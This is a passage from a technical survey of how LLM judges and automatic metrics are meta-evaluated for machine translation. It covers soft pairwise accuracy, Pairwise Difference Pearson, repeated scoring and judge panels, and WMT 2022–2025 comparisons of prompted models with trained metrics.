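Plain pairwise accuracy gives a narrow, uncertain win the same credit as a clear one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also accounts for how confidently the judge and people prefer one system to another. WMT adopted it as its official system-level measure in 2024.

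SPA measures confidence with a permutation test. For each input, a program randomly either swaps the scores of systems A and B or leaves them alone, and then it recalculates the difference between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which A's lead over B is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that the scores clearly favor A, a value near 1 that they clearly favor B, and 0.5 that they don't separate the two. The program calculates one p-value from the human scores and another from the judge's, and SPA is

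SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |p(human) − p(judge)|)

Suppose the human p-value for a pair is 0.01 and the judge's is 0.40. Both favor A, so plain accuracy counts the pair as correct, but the judge's scores give much weaker evidence for A. The pair contributes 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 to SPA. If the judge's p-value were 0.60, it would slightly favor B. The pair's contribution to plain accuracy would fall from 1 to 0, but its contribution to SPA would fall only from 0.61 to 0.41.

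The example with three inputs has only eight ways to swap or keep the scores, so we can calculate the p-values exactly.

| System pair | Human p-value | Judge's p-value | Contribution to SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| A and C | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| B and C | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.750 |

The average is 0.875, compared with a plain accuracy of 1. None of the p-values is close to 0, because three inputs are too few to rank with confidence.

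SPA also penalizes a judge when its scores clearly separate two systems but the human scores do not. This is reasonable if the systems are equally good, but a judge with less random error than the raters may be penalized for detecting a real difference that the human scores are too noisy to show.

In practice, SPA and plain accuracy differ mainly in how finely they distinguish between judges. Lavie and colleagues calculated both for the judges at WMT in 2025 and found similar values and rankings, but SPA separated the judges into 20 groups with statistically significant differences between them, while plain accuracy separated them into only 10.

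### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Accuracy with ties ignores how far apart two outputs are, so confusing a perfect translation with a nearly perfect one costs as much as confusing it with nonsense. Dilanni and Deutsch's alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), also uses the size of the difference. It takes every pair of outputs for the same input, calculates the difference in human scores (Δh) and in the judge's scores (Δm), and correlates the two over all inputs together. Each pair enters in both directions, A minus B and B minus A, so the differences average zero and Pearson's formula becomes

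PDP = Σ(Δh × Δm) / √[Σ(Δh)² × Σ(Δm)²]

For input 1 of the example, the human differences for A−B, A−C and B−C are 20, 30 and 10, and the judge's are −10, −5 and 5. The products are −200, −150 and 50, which add up to −300. Inputs 2 and 3 add 200 and 400, bringing the total to 300. Across all three inputs, the squared differences add up to 4,200 for people and 2,200 for the judge, so PDP = 300/√(4,200 × 2,200) = 0.10.

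A pooled Pearson correlation is mathematically the same as a correlation over the differences between all pairs of outputs, including pairs from different inputs. PDP uses only pairs from the same input, so recognizing hard sentences doesn't raise a metric's score. The handicapped metric that uses only the source scores exactly 0.

Averaging the Pearson correlations for each input would also avoid comparisons between inputs, but it can make trivial errors look important. If nine translations of a sentence are perfect and the tenth has a misplaced comma, that comma accounts for all the variation in the human scores. The correlation for this sentence then depends entirely on how the judge treats the comma, and the sentence counts as much in the average as one with serious errors. In PDP, the same sentence has little influence because the differences between its translations' scores are small.

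To test PDP, Dilanni and Deutsch treated new human ratings of the WMT 2023 translations as if they were metric scores. Human raters should agree with each other more than metrics agree with them, so a good measure should rank these ratings at the top. For English–German, PDP ranked the two new sets of ratings first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This is good evidence for PDP if the raters were careful, though a metric with less random error than people could correctly rank above them.

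A single extreme score can distort PDP. PDP also assumes that raters spread their scores by similar amounts, so raters who use the whole scale have more influence on the result than those who stay between 70 and 90.

According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, WMT's official 2026 evaluation ranked judges by the average of "screen-based" PDP for segments and SPA for systems. "Screen-based" probably means that PDP compared only translations a rater saw together, since WMT planned to show raters three at a time. If so, each difference is between scores from the same rater, so it isn't affected by some raters being stricter than others.

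The average of PDP and SPA has no simple interpretation, because PDP is a correlation and SPA is a kind of accuracy. Among the judges listed in *Hy-MT3*, PDP varied more (0.43 to 0.74) than SPA (0.72 to 0.92), so it had more influence on the ranking.

### Small numbers of systems

System-level results are often less precise than they look because the number of systems is small. N systems make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Lai and colleagues compared nine systems, counting the human-written references as one, which makes 36 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.8 percentage points. An accuracy of 94.4 percent means 34 pairs were ranked correctly and 91.7 percent means 33 were, so the two results differ by a single pair, which could be a close one.

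An accuracy of 90 percent would have a standard error of 5 points even if the 36 pairs were independent. They are not, because each system appears in eight of them. A judge that badly misjudges one system can get all eight wrong and lose 22 points of accuracy. With only three systems, as in the worked example, a judge that ranked them at random would get a perfect score one time in six.

Having few system pairs also causes ties between judges. The 2022 English–German data had 14 systems, which allows 92 possible values of pairwise accuracy, but the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared took only 11 of them. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gave each metric a different value. It also changed less than pairwise accuracy when they left out some of the systems, though it doesn't replace evidence from more systems.

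The human ranking is uncertain too, so *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends reporting an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy next to the results.

### Comparing figures from different studies

A figure for agreement is hard to interpret unless the measure is named. For the 2022 English–German data, *Ties Matter* reports MetricX's agreement as 0.270 under τb, 0.381 under τ10 and 0.605 under tie-calibrated accuracy, all calculated from the same scores and human ratings. The choice of measure can also change how judges rank against each other. Among 18 metrics, GPT-4 with the GEMBA prompt ranked first under τb, 15th under τ10 and 6th under tie-calibrated accuracy.

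The score an uninformative judge would get also depends on the measure. It is about 0 for tau and PDP, and about 50 percent for pairwise accuracy between systems. For tie-calibrated accuracy, it depends on how often people rated two outputs as equal. A metric that always gave the same score reached 53.4 percent for English–German but 44.4 percent for English–Russian, so an accuracy of 55 percent would be poor for English–German and respectable for English–Russian. Some papers, including that of Lai and colleagues, multiply tau by 100. If there are no ties, a tau of 60 on this scale means that 80 percent of the pairs are in the right order, not 60 percent.

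WMT's tests change from year to year, so a judge's agreement with human ratings can rise or fall even if the judge and the measure stay the same. In 2025, WMT chose source texts that were hard to translate and collected human ratings only for the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. The segments were also longer, and *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) found that metrics' segment-level accuracy tends to rise with segment length. In 2026, WMT added languages such as Kazakh and Northern Sámi and switched to contrastive ESA ratings. It also replaced reference translations written from scratch with ones that people had edited from machine output or that programs had generated and selected. Only a comparison on the same outputs, ratings and measure shows which of two judges agrees better with people.

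## What repeated scoring and averaging achieve

When a judge gives the same text different scores, researchers can score the text several times and average the results. Averaging helps more when a larger share of the judge's error changes from call to call.

### A simple model of error

Suppose that every score has three parts:

score = true quality + systematic error + random error

True quality is the score that careful human raters would settle on. For a given text, the systematic error is the same on every call. The random error changes from call to call and averages zero. Its variance, the average of its square, is σ².

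Averaging K calls leaves the true quality and the systematic error as they are. If the random errors are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of K errors has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K²:

variance of the average = Kσ² / K² = σ² / K

Averaging several calls divides the typical error by the square root of the number of calls. If a single call is typically off by 10 points, the average of four calls is typically off by 5 and the average of ten by 3.2.

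A system's score is itself an average over n texts, which divides the variance by n as well:

variance of a system's score = σ² / (nK)

Averaging over 400 texts, with one call each, shrinks a typical random error of 10 points per text to 0.5 points in the system's score. Ten calls per text would shrink it to 0.16, but an error of half a point is rarely enough to reverse the ranking of two systems. A 10-point error on one text can easily reverse the ranking of two translations of it. Random error therefore harms sample-level agreement much more than system-level agreement, so repeated calls can help more at the sample level.

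Averaging over many texts also cancels some systematic error. A judge may score one text too harshly and another too leniently on every call. Scoring more texts reduces the effect of such errors on a system's average, but scoring the same texts repeatedly doesn't. Neither method removes a bias toward one system's style.

The formulas fail if the random errors are not independent. In an extreme case, the service stores its first reply and returns it whenever the same request is repeated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that initially 99.8 percent of repeated requests returned the stored reply. Averaging such replies does not reduce the random error, and the judge looks perfectly consistent because the replies are copies.

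### From reliability to agreement with people

The reliability of a single call, ρ₁, is the share of the variation in scores across texts that is not random error. If τ² is the variance of the part that repeats, then ρ₁ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). *Measured or Real?* (2026) shows that replacing σ² with σ²/K gives the Spearman–Brown formula of 1910, the reliability of an average of K calls:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

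The part that repeats includes systematic error, so a reliable judge can still be wrong.

Random error lowers a judge's correlation with human ratings because it adds variation that has nothing to do with them. Spearman's attenuation formula of 1904 gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = correlation without random error × √reliability

Averaging K calls instead of using one therefore multiplies the correlation with human ratings by √(ρ_K/ρ₁). If a judge has a single-call reliability of 0.5, the average of ten calls has a reliability of 5/5.5 = 0.91. A single-call correlation of 0.40 with human ratings could then rise to 0.40 × √(0.91/0.50) = 0.54. The table compares this judge with a steadier one that starts from the same correlation.

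| Calls per text | Unsteady judge: reliability | Correlation | Steady judge: reliability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few calls, and averaging adds little when the judge's scores are already consistent. Under the model's assumptions, the formula is exact for Pearson's correlation, but it is only a rough guide for rank measures such as Kendall's tau.

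Random error in the human ratings lowers the correlation in the same way, and calling the judge again doesn't reduce that error. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which human ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Under the usual assumptions, even an error-free measure would correlate with those ratings at no more than √0.093, or about 0.30.

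### Ten scores for one headline

Junczys-Dowmunt's GEMBA-MQM V2, built on GPT-4.1-mini, lists the errors in each segment ten times and combines the ten resulting scores. His example is a German translation of the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition". The translation wrongly renders the verb "center" as a noun, giving "Wasserzentrum" (water center).

With the weights of the original GEMBA-MQM (25, 5 and 1), the ten runs gave

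−50, −11, −6, −6, −11, −6, −6, −55, −6, −11.

In the −50 run, the model marked the mistranslation and a missing word for "exhibition" as critical errors. In five other runs, it marked only one major and one minor error.

The program first removes outliers, meaning scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is −16.8 and the standard deviation about 18, so the cutoff is near −53. The −55 goes and the −50 stays. The program then ranks the remaining nine scores from best to worst, gives each a weight of 1 divided by its rank, and takes the weighted average. The five scores of −6 contribute 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 13.70 to the total penalty, the three of −11 contribute 4.78, and the −50 contributes 5.56. The nine weights add up to 2.829, so the result is

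−(13.70 + 4.78 + 5.56) / 2.829 = −8.50

The plain mean of the nine scores is about −12.55. The weighted average is less severe because the best score gets 35 percent of the weight and the score of −50 gets only 4 percent. Junczys-Dowmunt chose these weights because language models often mark errors that are not there, so the weighting is also meant to correct a systematic bias that plain averaging would leave in place.

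The outlier rule can change the result for a single segment considerably. If the cutoff had also removed the −50, the result would have been −6.80.

### What ten runs gained

On WMT's 2024 data, nine single runs had average agreement with human ratings of 0.716 to 0.723, and the combination reached 0.728. These figures average soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments across three language pairs. The paper says that aggregation improved on every individual run in every category, but its system-level results contradict this.

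| Level and language pair | Nine single runs | Combination | Single runs that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, English–German | 0.808–0.836 | 0.829 | 2 |
| System, English–Spanish | 0.801–0.840 | 0.823 | 4 |
| System, Japanese–Chinese | 0.904–0.924 | 0.921 | 2 |
| Segment, English–German | 0.534–0.541 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Segment, English–Spanish | 0.685–0.688 | 0.688 | 0 (one tied) |
| Segment, Japanese–Chinese | 0.544–0.555 | 0.557 | 0 |

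Run 3 ranked the English–German systems better than the combination did (0.836 against 0.829), but the combination beat the average single run by 0.003 to 0.009 in all three language pairs. No single run beat the combination at the segment level.

The difference between the segment and system levels is clearer on the 2023 data with that year's original measures. A single run's segment-level correlation averaged 0.561 for English–German, 0.450 for Hebrew–English and 0.535 for Chinese–English. The combination raised these to 0.597, 0.463 and 0.562. System-level correlations changed by no more than 0.003, as expected from the model.

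These gains give a rough estimate of the random error. If the combination worked like a plain average, a rise from 0.561 to 0.597 with ten calls would imply a single-call reliability of about 0.87, and even unlimited calls would reach only about 0.60. Most of the remaining disagreement with people must therefore come from systematic error and from noise in the human ratings.

Reducing random error may account for even less of the gain than this suggests, because the combination also gives more weight to runs in which the model marked fewer errors and produces finer scores, so fewer translations tie. Junczys-Dowmunt reports that the combination beat the plain mean, the geometric mean and the best of the ten scores, but the results table doesn't include these alternatives, so it is unknown how much each effect contributes.

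The judge can have a reliability of 0.87 even though it scored one headline −6 in one call and −55 in another. This is because reliability compares the variation between calls with the variation between segments, and MQM scores also differ greatly between segments.

### How many calls are worth paying for

A few repeats can help when the judge has to choose between labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking a majority vote over three runs on SummaC, instead of using single runs, raised accuracy from 59.1 to 61.4 percent for Llama 3.1, from 69.8 to 72.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4 to 80.6 percent for Qwen3.

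*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) gives the most detailed cost figures. For each of about 1,750 prompts, the judges scored four chatbot responses from 1 to 10 and had to give the best one the highest score. The table shows accuracy at temperature 1 and cost relative to one GPT-5.4 call per response.

| Judge | Calls per response | Accuracy | Relative cost |
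|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with one extra sentence of criteria | 1 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 |

Eight replies cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once. Averaging three replies gave about 70 percent of the gain from averaging eight. Small models gained more than large ones, so eight replies from a small model were much better value than one from GPT-5.4.

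Much of the improvement comes from breaking ties, which the study counts as errors. With GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20.4 to 4.5 percent of the prompts while accuracy rose by 9.8 points. Averaging therefore seems to have resolved roughly six in ten of the former ties correctly and the rest incorrectly. Choosing at random between two tied responses would be correct half the time if one of the two was always the best. The accuracy gain would be smaller if ties received partial credit.

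Close comparisons need more calls. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 verdicts on average, and 15 for the least stable questions, to have a 95 percent probability of matching the majority of 50 calls. This measures agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, so if that verdict is wrong, adding calls makes the vote more likely to be wrong too.

Newer judges may leave less random error to average out. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges looked for the step at which an AI agent went wrong. The GPT-6 judges gave the same answer in all three passes on at least 15 of 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on at most 8. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), averaging several GPT-5 scores raised the correlation with the average human rating only modestly, while averaging more human raters helped substantially. Neither study concerns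 translation, but both suggest trying a few repeats on a sample before paying for ten on every text.

It also makes sense to score some texts more times than others. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives the next call to the text with the largest σ²/K, where σ is the standard deviation of the text's scores and K is the number of calls it has already had. Suppose one text has a standard deviation of 20 after four calls, and another has a standard deviation of 5 after one call. The values are 400/4 = 100 and 25/1 = 25, so the first text gets the next call. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices.

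When ranking systems, it is usually better to spend money on more texts than on more calls per text, unless additional texts are expensive or hard to find. Suppose the true gap between two systems varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the random error in each call's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. With n texts and K calls per text for each system, the variance of the measured average gap is (15² + 2 × 10²/K)/n. A thousand calls per system give a typical error of 0.65 points when spread over 1,000 texts, but 1.57 points when each of 100 texts gets ten calls.

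### The limit for a single judge

More texts don't remove a judge's preference for particular systems. Anand estimated the size of such preferences from 350,000 scores given by nine judges to 42 chatbot set-ups. With one judge and unlimited texts, the reliability of the system scores approaches

limit = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems that is common to all judges, and σ_sj² is the variance from different judges scoring different systems higher. On MT-Bench questions, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 across the six current judges.

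Changing the task raised the limit more than adding questions did. The limit was 0.62 with a generic 0–5 scale and 0.80 with MT-Bench's own prompt, which uses a 1–10 scale and reference answers. It was about 0.99 when the judges chose between a system's answer and a fixed alternative. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair has to be judged in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. These figures measure agreement among judges, so they can't reveal a preference that all the judges share.

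### Panels of different models

A panel replaces repeated calls to one model with calls to several models, in the hope that their systematic errors differ. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between judges' errors is r, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on language inference, which includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. On one dataset the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6.

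The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time on this dataset, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other datasets the best judge was more accurate than the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent. Verga and colleagues (2024) had reported more favorable results for panels, but they compared panels with the average member, which is an easier standard according to Kohli. A panel can still protect against choosing a bad judge, because nobody knows which judge is best without human labels.

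Adding more judges to a panel helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two independent votes on the same three datasets. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

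The same formula applies to repeated votes from one model. If the votes' errors had a correlation of 0.9, ten votes would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes (10/9.1). Yang and colleagues also found that majority voting is not a general way to make judges more reliable, because the votes are not independent.

The choice of judges on a panel matters more than their number. When Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two of the five or seven most accurate judges with less accurate models that made different mistakes, the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the benefit of adding judges leveled off at about three. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where models rated debate speeches, combining weak judges helped slightly and combining strong ones had no effect.

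Most of this evidence comes from choosing labels or rating chatbot answers. When Popov and colleagues combined three models to mark translation errors, the combination did beat the best of them, but at a much higher cost.

### Remedies that need no extra calls

Taking the expected value of a score, as G-Eval does, gives much of the benefit of repeated sampling with only one call, because the average of many sampled scores would approach the same value. It is the cheapest way to reduce random error when the provider reveals the probability of each score, but it usually works better if the judge doesn't explain its score first.

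When several systems produce the same output, it is simplest to score it once and reuse the score. This would have prevented ChatGPT's scores of 90 and 100 for identical sentences, and it saves money. The reused score may still be wrong, but the error is the same for every system and cancels when they are compared on that text. If all the versions go into one request, as they did for Lai and colleagues, the program has to remove duplicates before it builds the request. Stored scores should not be used to test the judge's consistency, as Anand's stored replies show.

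Temperature 0 makes scores more repeatable at no extra cost, but not more accurate. The judge gives its most likely score each time, even when the average of its possible scores would be closer to the human rating, so some of the random error becomes systematic. In Lail and Markham's tests, a single GPT-5.4 call was about as accurate at temperature 0 (72.5 percent) as at temperature 1 (71.7 percent). With eight calls, accuracy was clearly higher at temperature 1 (81.5 percent) than at temperature 0 (77.1 percent). Even at temperature 0, eight calls beat one by 4.6 points because the replies still varied.

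Pinning the model version prevents drift between evaluations but does not reduce variation between calls. In Anand's audit of published papers that used a language model as a judge to compare systems, only 38.8 percent named a pinned version.

### Reducing systematic error

Repeated calls can reduce a systematic error if the calls vary the condition that causes it. For example, showing response A first in half of the calls and response B first in the other half largely cancels a preference for the first position. Varying the wording of the instructions can likewise reduce errors that depend on the wording. This takes no more calls than repeating the same prompt, so identical repeats are hard to justify when the judge compares two responses.

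An error that survives all such changes needs human ratings to detect it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample with human labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong and corrects its results accordingly. Suppose the sample shows that a judge accepts 90 percent of good summaries and 30 percent of bad ones, and that it accepts 60 percent of a new system's summaries. The share of good summaries is then

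(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50 percent.

A thousand more calls to the same judge would only confirm the 60 percent. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new system's output as on the labelled sample, so the sample should come from similar texts and systems. It also corrects only the overall share and doesn't identify which accepted summaries are bad.

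## Translation: prompted models against trained metrics

In 2023, prompted judges first overtook trained metrics at ranking translation systems. In Kocmi and Federmann's tests on WMT's 2022 data, GPT-4, given the main GEMBA prompt and a reference translation, ordered 89.8 percent of the 274 system pairs correctly. BLEURT-20, a later, multilingual version of BLEURT, ordered 84.7 percent correctly, and COMET-22 83.9 percent. GPT-4 therefore got 14 more pairs right than BLEURT-20.

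On individual segments, the best trained metrics agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. The choice of model also mattered, since ChatGPT with the same prompt ordered 81.0 percent of the pairs correctly, fewer than either trained metric.

*TQLite* (2026) reran the GEMBA-MQM prompt on the 2022 data with newer models, and results again differed between scoring segments and ranking systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on Chinese–English segments but did worse than other models at ranking translation systems. Google's Gemma 3 models were the best open models, while Qwen3 models did badly because they marked far more errors than the others.

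### Trained metrics in 2023 and 2024

Trained metrics stayed at or near the top in the next two campaigns. In 2024, the WMT organizers compared judges with MQM ratings for three language pairs and averaged their agreement at the system and segment levels. The leading group was MetaMetrics-MT, a combination of existing metrics (0.725), MetricX-24 (0.721) and xCOMET (0.719). GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge that used no reference translations, came just behind at 0.711, ahead of the older trained metrics COMET-22 (0.688) and BLEURT-20 (0.686).

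The organizers concluded, as they had in 2023, that trained metrics still worked well, even on translations written by large language models. Junczys-Dowmunt's ten-run combination later reached 0.728 on the same data, but the human ratings were public by then, so this was a weaker test than entering the campaign.

### The 2025 campaign

In 2025, trained metrics fell well behind prompted models at ranking systems, and metrics that use no human ratings did best on individual segments. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 judges on 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. The source texts were deliberately difficult and came from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. Most segments were about a paragraph long. About 20 systems translated them into each language.

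The table shows two of the twelve general models that the organizers prompted, alongside other judges. Neither of these two models saw a reference. The figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The system column shows soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment column shows accuracy with tie calibration. The baselines did not include BLEURT, so the campaign provides no direct evidence about it.

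| Judge | Type | Reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA V2 | Prompted, ten runs | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Word vectors, no ratings | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | Optional | 0.711 | 0.530 |
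| COMET-22 | Trained | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Trained | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

YiSi-1 compares the word vectors of the translation and the reference, much as BERTScore does, and gives more weight to rare words. TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a prompt that guides it systematically through the evaluation. TASER-Ref was the only judge to come close to the best at both levels, and had the highest average across the two (0.698). YiSi-1 was second with 0.674, while COMET-22 reached 0.624 and Claude 4 reached 0.593.

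Not every prompted model did well. At the system level, Mistral 7B scored 0.527 and the small version of Aya Expanse scored 0.576, both far below chrF.

For English–Italian and English–Maasai, where no judge had a reference, prompted judges kept their lead in ranking systems. GEMBA V2 scored 0.764 and GPT-4.1 0.725, compared with 0.583 for MetricX-25. In scoring segments, the three were close, at 0.512, 0.496 and 0.514 respectively.

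### Why Claude 4 scored below chance

Claude 4's segment-level accuracy of 0.352 is lower than random guessing would give, as is the 0.368 that DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model both scored. A baseline that saw only the source text, and so was right only when people had rated two translations equally, had an accuracy of 0.193, which means about 19 percent of pairs were ties. A judge that ranked translations at random and never gave ties would get half of the other 81 percent right, for an accuracy of 0.40.

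These models probably lost most of their accuracy by giving too many translations the same score. Suppose a judge ties on half of all pairs, whatever people thought of them. In the other half, it picks the better translation 65 percent of the time when people had a preference. Its accuracy is then

0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.36.

Such a judge has some ability to tell good translations from bad ones, but it scores lower on this measure than one that guesses. Ties lowered scores less in the 2022 English–German data, where people gave tied ratings much more often.

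Lavie and colleagues don't report how often each model tied, so this explanation is an inference. GEMBA V2, which breaks many ties by averaging ten runs, scored 0.533 with GPT-4.1-mini, while a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.489. This supports the explanation, though the prompts also differed. Ties can't explain why COMET-22 and MetricX-25 fell behind chrF, because trained metrics rarely produce them.

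### Systems tuned to a metric

Developers had optimized some of the translation systems for the same metrics that were then used to judge them. A developer can use a metric as the reward in training, or generate many translations of each text and keep the one the metric rates highest. Both methods select for real quality, but also for translations that the metric overrates. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranked the systems by automatic scores before the human ratings arrived, warned that its ranking might favor systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations.

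Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating the system-level results using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned, mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Judge | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
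| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

Tuning accounts for most of COMET-22's disadvantage against chrF, which shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, but for only half of its disadvantage against GPT-4.1, which fell from 0.140 to 0.070. CometKiwi, a natural choice for picking among candidates because it needs no reference, hardly recovered.

The largest rise, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a deliberately limited trained metric that takes only the translation as input. Nobody would tune a system to that metric on purpose, so tuned systems may produce a kind of text that trained metrics in general overrate. Switching from one trained metric to another may therefore not avoid the problem. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

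The recalculation covers only the ranking of systems. It doesn't show whether tuning also lowered COMET-22's agreement with people on individual segments.

### Good and bad references

Overlap metrics did much worse in language pairs with poor references. Human raters put the reference translation alone in first place in five language pairs, but around the middle of the field in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. The average system-level figure was lower in these three pairs than in the first five by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which was not given references.

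Some small general models improved sharply in the group with poor references, by 0.199 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.201 for Command R7B. Bad references can't be the cause, because these models weren't given the references either. Language is a more likely cause, since small models handle Russian, Chinese and German well, while the group with good references includes Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. The comparison mixes the effects of language and reference quality, so poor references could harm overlap metrics more or less than the figures suggest.

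It is also unclear how much a reference helps a strong prompted judge. TASER-Ref beat the version without references by 0.013 at the system level and 0.050 at the segment level. But it was also ahead, by 0.028 and 0.035, in the two language pairs that had no references, so something else about the two versions, perhaps the prompt, must account for part of the difference.

Reference quality helps explain where chrF did well, but not why it did better relative to trained metrics than in earlier years. COMET-22 used the same references, and poor ones hurt it less.

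### Long segments

Lavie and colleagues suggest that having fewer, longer segments may have contributed to the unusual results, but they didn't test this. Length could plausibly hurt trained metrics, since most were trained on single sentences.

One way to handle long texts is to split them. Using data from 2023 and 2024, *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (2025) compared scoring a text sentence by sentence with a trained metric to giving the whole text to a general model. Splitting was more reliable across language pairs. The version entered in 2025, SEGALE-QE, matches each sentence of the translation with the source, scores the matched sentences with MetricX and averages the results. Missing or added sentences get the worst possible score.

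In the 2025 campaign, SEGALE-QE scored 0.654 at the system level and 0.509 at the segment level. MetricX-25, run without references or splitting, scored slightly higher on both (0.681 and 0.524). The two may use different versions of MetricX, but the comparison does not suggest that long inputs were the main problem.

The same team also entered a Qwen3 model that scored all translations of a text together, which had helped on the older data. In 2025 this joint version scored 0.737 for systems and 0.391 for segments, compared with 0.736 and 0.399 for the team's other Qwen3 entry. Both prompted entries ranked systems better than SEGALE-QE but did far worse on segments.

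Longer segments might favor judges that can use context, but this ability may do little to improve their agreement with human scores if those scores barely reflect context. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), human raters gave average ESA scores of 85.6, 86.1 and 86.9 under three conditions that differed in document context. All 14 automatic metrics in the study also gave equivalent scores to two of the conditions.

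### Catastrophic translations

In 2025, some translation systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, and most automatic judges missed many of these failures. Systems translated into the wrong variety of Arabic, produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic.

Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if a human rater gave it less than 10 out of 100. For each judge, they chose the cutoff score that best separated these translations from the rest. The table gives F1, which is high only when a judge catches most of the catastrophic translations and wrongly flags few others. The first row shows how well a second human rater identified the catastrophic translations.

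| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Metric that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The high Arabic scores are weak evidence that the automatic judges work well. If about 61 percent of the translations were catastrophic, a judge could score 76 percent by flagging every translation, and nearly all the automatic judges scored only between 76 and 84 percent. The Serbian results distinguish the judges better, with the two large general models well ahead of COMET-22.

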